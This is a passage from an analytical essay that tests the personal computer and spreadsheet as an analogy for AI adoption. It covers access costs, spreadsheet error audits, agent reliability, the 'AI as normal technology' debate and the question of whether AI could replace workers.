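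Evans does not think dedicated products will always be better than general-purpose tools. An accounting firm that hires thousands of graduates a year needs dedicated software to manage them, while a firm that hires ten can use e-mail and a shared spreadsheet. With AI, the smaller firm may be able to keep using its spreadsheet for longer as it grows. He thinks AI moves the point at which a company needs a dedicated product, but he leaves open how far.

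### A model that needs no application

An Apple II could not edit a letter until someone had written a word processor for it. The same language model can dispute a parking ticket and help with a tax return, although nobody wrote software for either task. Evans himself states this objection. If it is right, AI lacks the need for task-specific software that made personal computers spread from one profession to the next, and the example of the lawyer who had no use for VisiCalc is a poor guide to what lawyers will do with AI.

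In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach describes an app built by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. The app read the text in a photograph of a restaurant menu, generated a picture of each dish and displayed a new menu. Karpathy then found that he could give the photograph to Google's Gemini, ask for the pictures in one sentence, and get the finished menu back. He concluded that his app "shouldn't exist."

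An agent might also find uses that people miss. With access to a firm's files and e-mail, it could find that forty people copy the same figures into a report every Friday and offer to do the copying for them. Evans says that companies now look for such uses by sending in an engineer who knows what AI can build. If agents could find them reliably, people would no longer have to do the step that he considers hardest.

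So far the AI companies' behaviour suggests that agents cannot find uses for AI by themselves. OpenAI employs engineers who work at customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere, and Evans reports that the big laboratories have set up businesses to help customers deploy AI. They would have less reason to pay for this if their agents could find the uses.

The menu is also an easy case because Karpathy already knew what he wanted and didn't need anyone's permission to change how he did it. An agent can write new supplier-payment software in an afternoon, but five departments still have to agree to use it. General models are therefore most likely to depart from the history of the personal computer in work that one person controls, while Evans's argument is much stronger for work that crosses departments.

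### What access costs

An Apple II that could run VisiCalc, with a disk drive, monitor and printer, listed for $2,875 in 1979, which Evans puts at around $12,000 in 2024 money. That sum would pay for fifty years of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription, and many people use the free version.

Much of this difference comes from when each technology arrived. People who try a chatbot already have a computer or phone and an Internet connection. A researcher interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2024) gave this as one reason for generative AI's fast adoption and suggested thinking of it as an addition to the Internet. The closest match in 1979 is someone who already owned a suitable Apple II. For that person, the cost of VisiCalc was similar to that of a chatbot subscription today. VisiCalc cost $99.50, or a little over $400 in 2024 money, and a year of the subscription costs $240.

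Price affected how people came to use personal computers. Few businesses would spend $2,875 on one without a task in mind, so an accountant usually knew what the machine was for before buying it. An employee with a chatbot already has the tool and has to look for a use.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compare AI with home Internet access in the 1990s. Internet prices fell gradually, and people practised at work or at a friend's house before they bought a connection. A new AI feature, by contrast, reaches hundreds of millions of people on the same day, and each of them has to decide whether to use it. They think this makes the spread of AI feel dramatically faster than it is, but has probably sped it up only slightly.

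Forecasts based on the earlier technologies may underestimate the effect of letting so many people experiment with AI cheaply. But low prices do little to reduce the time and expense of reorganising work, the obstacle Paul David found in the history of electric motors. Price is part of the negative analogy, and this difference weakens forecasts about how soon people will try AI more than forecasts about how soon companies will reorganise around it.

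### Consumers before institutions

In *Power to the people*, published in April 2025, Karpathy argued that language models had reversed the usual order in which technologies spread. Electricity, computers and satellite navigation began with governments or the military, moved to companies and reached individuals last. ChatGPT started with individuals. It had 400 million weekly users by then, but had affected companies and governments much less.

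He gave several reasons. A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, but its answers are shallow and sometimes wrong. This helps a shopkeeper who cannot afford a lawyer more than a company that already employs several. Organisations also have to fit a model in with their older systems, security rules and legal duties, and one serious error can get an employee fired. Large organisations also change slowly.

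Karpathy's list is right about computers in general, which governments and large companies had decades before households did, but less right about the personal computer. Apple first aimed the Apple II at hobbyists, schools and homes, and like ChatGPT, the machine often reached employees before their employers had decided what to do about it.

But the Apple II reached very few people. Apple had sold about 131,000 of them by the end of October 1980, when the United States had about 80 million households. Even if every machine had gone to a different American home, only about one home in 600 would have had one. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users three and a half years after its release. Bick and colleagues found that generative AI's lead over the personal computer was larger in overall use than in use at work. The two technologies spread in partly the same direction, but on very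 different scales.

Karpathy's second and third reasons, complexity and inertia, applied to personal computers too, so they support the analogy. His first reason does not support it, because VisiCalc was narrow and exact, and was most useful to people who already understood budgets. If AI mainly helps people with tasks they know little about, many of its benefits may never show up in a company's accounts. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain a lease instead of paying a solicitor $300 is better off, but the solicitor's recorded output falls by $300.

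Karpathy also warned that the pattern might not last. In early 2025 Bill Gates used the same ChatGPT as everyone else, because no amount of money could buy a much better one. Agents have since changed this, because a company can pay for hundreds of them to work on a problem for days, which few households would do.

### Exact sums and wrong spreadsheets

Spreadsheets and language models seem to differ most clearly in how reliable their answers are. A spreadsheet gives the same answer every time it does the same sum, but a language model generates words partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question, and some of them will be wrong.

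It matters less than one might expect, because spreadsheets in real offices are often wrong too. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected the results of audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using. The table combines figures from Panko (2000), *Spreadsheet Errors*, and Panko (2016), *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What counted as an error |
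|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin, 1987 | 19 | 21% | Serious errors |
| Butler, 1992 | 273 | 11% | Errors large enough to require more tax |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | 91% | Major errors |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | Errors large enough to require more tax |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2001 | 30 | 100% | Not stated |

People usually quote Panko's later paper, which reports that close inspection found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets. His earlier paper reports errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets across all the audits up to 2000. He prefers the higher figures because the older audits used methods that probably missed most errors. That is reasonable, but companies are more likely to pay for an audit of a large or important spreadsheet than of a simple list, so 94% is not a good estimate for spreadsheets in general.

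Large spreadsheets go wrong so often because every cell adds a small chance of error. In 14 laboratory studies, people working alone made a mistake in 3.9% of the cells they filled in. At that rate, a total that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance (1 − 0.961²⁵) of being affected by at least one mistake, and a total that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance. The tax audit of 2000 found mistakes in only about 0.4% of cells, which would make the chance 33% for 100 cells. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* questions whether laboratory results apply to real work, since nobody had watched people closely enough while they built spreadsheets at work.

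People who make these mistakes rarely suspect it. In one experiment, the typical participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% had made one. When the participants heard that figure in class, well over half still raised their hands to say they were probably among the 14% who had made no errors.

Panko blames spreadsheet errors on people rather than the software, and he is right that a spreadsheet correctly calculates whatever formula someone gives it. But a manager who reads the wrong profit is misled whether a person or the software caused the error. Businesses have still used spreadsheets for more than forty years, so errors in the final result need not stop AI from spreading either.

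Variable errors are still harder to manage than fixed ones. A wrong formula stays in its cell until someone corrects it, and then it stays correct, whereas a model can get the same thing right one day and wrong the next. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

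Two agents that each complete 90% of their tasks correctly would get the same score on an ordinary accuracy test, even if they fail in different ways. One might always fail at the same tenth of its tasks, so its owner can learn to give those to somebody else. If the other has a one in ten chance of failing at any task and does the same job every working day, it will get through a five-day week without a mistake only 59% of the time.

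How much this matters depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand, and a model gets it right nine times in ten. If an employee can check each result in two minutes and redo the failures by hand, the average time falls to three minutes. If checking takes nine minutes, the average is ten, and the model saves no time. A contract can look right and still be wrong, so checking one may take nearly as long as writing it.

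Agents can also avoid some of the problem by using exact tools. When someone asks for a total, an agent can write a spreadsheet formula or a short program that does the sum the same way every time. The agent may write the wrong formula, as people do, but somebody can then find and fix it.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a growing gap between models' performance on tasks with easily checked answers and their performance on open-ended ones. The three researchers asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These are early results from a small number of cases, and newer models may do better. But they fit the example of the two checking times, since nobody can judge a research paper in two minutes.

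### A tool that keeps changing

VisiCalc could do little more in 1981 than in 1979, so an accountant who found no use for it in its first year had no reason to try it again in its second.

With AI, that accountant should try again. Early in 2026 Karpathy wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By the end of the year agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI had proved major open conjectures in mathematics.

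Personal computers improved quickly as well. Memory prices fell, the IBM PC replaced the Apple II in many offices, and Lotus 1-2-3 offered features that VisiCalc lacked. But businesses had to buy a new machine or program to get each improvement. Chatbot users often get a better model without doing anything, so improvements reach them faster.

Because of this difference, findings about what AI can do go out of date much faster than findings about VisiCalc did. A company that found a model too unreliable in 2024 cannot assume that current models are too, and a study of programmers from early 2025 may no longer hold.

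It is harder to say whether constant improvement will make companies reorganise sooner. Better models increase the reward for reorganising, but a company that redesigns its work around this year's agents may have to do it again next year, which is a reason to wait. This question belongs to the neutral analogy, because VisiCalc changed too little to show how constant improvement affects when companies reorganise.

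The mathematical proofs show an ability far beyond that of any spreadsheet, but they don't settle the question either. Unlike a proof, most office work needs the agreement of several departments, and a computer can't check it.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI with a class of technologies much wider than the personal computer, one that includes electricity and the Internet. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but they call it "normal" because they think it will do so over decades, as a tool that people remain in control of.

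Their argument depends on separating several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, gives an AI code editor as an example of a product and people making simple apps for themselves as an example of early use. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. The United States still runs air traffic control on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though better technology exists.

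This comparison passes Hesse's test better than most between AI and earlier technologies, because it includes a cause. If slow organisations delayed the benefits of electricity and computers, and today's organisations are just as slow, they should delay the benefits of AI too. Since the proposed cause is slow organisations, a disappointing new model is not evidence for the view, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, nor is an impressive one evidence against it.

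How people use the models is what counts. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their guide, ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, reached a similar conclusion in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* in November 2026. He writes that people learn about a tool from early adopters, try it, and keep it if it helps, and he finds the pattern so far normal and even boring.

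Some evidence makes generative AI look less ordinary. The guide noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but took about another year to reach 200 million, which looked like a slowdown. Growth then picked up. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of Americans, and only about six more months to reach 30%. The "thinking" models are also a less convincing example than they seem, because their use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically. Some barriers to using AI are product faults that a company can remove in a day.

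Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They say AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

They have also named recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, as the development most likely to prove them wrong. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near it. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, and that people should take the possibility seriously. He still thought that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, Kapoor and colleagues had made measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement the first item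 on a new research organisation's agenda. The exception makes their forecast less bold, but they deserve credit for stating it in advance.

### AI as a replacement for the worker

Other people think the search for a comparison is a mistake, because no earlier tool could do everything its user could. *AI is not a normal technology*, by the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), reduces the dispute to whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything people can. People will still have jobs only if it does not. The blogger has heard no good reason why AI could not learn any particular task, including managing other AIs. A company can pay people to record themselves doing the work and train the next model on the recordings.

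Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that people might soon build an AI system clever enough to develop its own successor, which would transform the economy. Spreadsheet software, by contrast, has always needed engineers to design better versions. Clark has unusually good information about what AI models can do, but he also has a commercial interest in how powerful people believe them to be.

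Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses human abilities, has debated Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions with them. He sees no reason to think that evolution made people as good as possible at forecasting. They answer that human ability includes the tools people use, including AI, and that extra computing power helps much less in forecasting than in chess, because trained teams already extract nearly everything useful from the available information. The two sides disagree partly about whether to compare AI with people working alone or with people using AI. An employer who can choose between a person using AI and AI alone needs to know whether the person adds anything.

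According to Autor and Thompson, accounting clerks' pay rose because the clerks kept the harder tasks. If AI does those tasks too, that reason no longer applies, and we can't use the history of the spreadsheet to predict either a good or a bad outcome.

But the automatic elevator is a precedent, because it took over everything the attendants were paid to do. It would be new for one technology to do this in many occupations at once, including those that displaced workers would otherwise move into. The blogger's argument also proves less than it appears to, because a task that nobody has shown to be impossible for AI may still take many years to automate, and an organisation may keep a person in charge of it for legal or political reasons after a model can do it.

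Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject this view on different grounds. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they trace today's debate about superhuman machines to the science fiction of the 1990s and argue that AI does not offer the prospect of a bureaucracy without people. The origin of an idea is not evidence against it, but their point about bureaucracy raises the same question of whether any work in an organisation has to remain with people.

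### Evidence that would separate the views

| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will spread as personal computers did, one use at a time | Companies get most of their gains from products built for particular tasks | Companies cancel such products because a general agent does the same work |
| AI is a normal technology | Models improve quickly while working hours spent with AI and output per hour rise slowly | Large organisations hand over whole functions to AI within a few years |
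| AI can replace the worker | Employment falls among experienced workers in many occupations, and AI takes the new jobs too | Models can do every task in an occupation, but employers go on hiring people for it |

The first two views are compatible, since dedicated products could be one of the things organisations need time to adopt. The best test of the first view is what companies spend money on. If in 2030 they are paying mainly for general models and agents, and getting results without specialised software, Evans will have been wrong about the most important part of the analogy.

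National growth could help distinguish the other two. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarises a keynote in which the economist Tyler Cowen said that human bottlenecks would limit AI to raising economic growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. After ten years, the economy would be 5% larger than if it had kept growing at 2%. Sustained growth of 5% or 10% a year would be very hard to reconcile with the bottlenecks that Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

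The evidence so far favours slow change, but less strongly than it may seem. In occupations exposed to AI, young workers have lost jobs but experienced ones have not. If AI can replace workers only once it can do everything they do, experienced workers are likely to keep their jobs until then. In that case, slow change is evidence against replacement only in occupations where the models are already good enough to do the whole job.

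Programming will probably be the first real test. Agents are better at it than at most office work, computers can check much of the result, and software companies are used to changing their tools. In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. If employers still want experienced programmers after several more generations of agents, the reason is more likely to be that people still do some of the work better than that organisations are slow to change. If employers stop hiring experienced programmers, what happened to accountants will be a much weaker guide to the future of other occupations.
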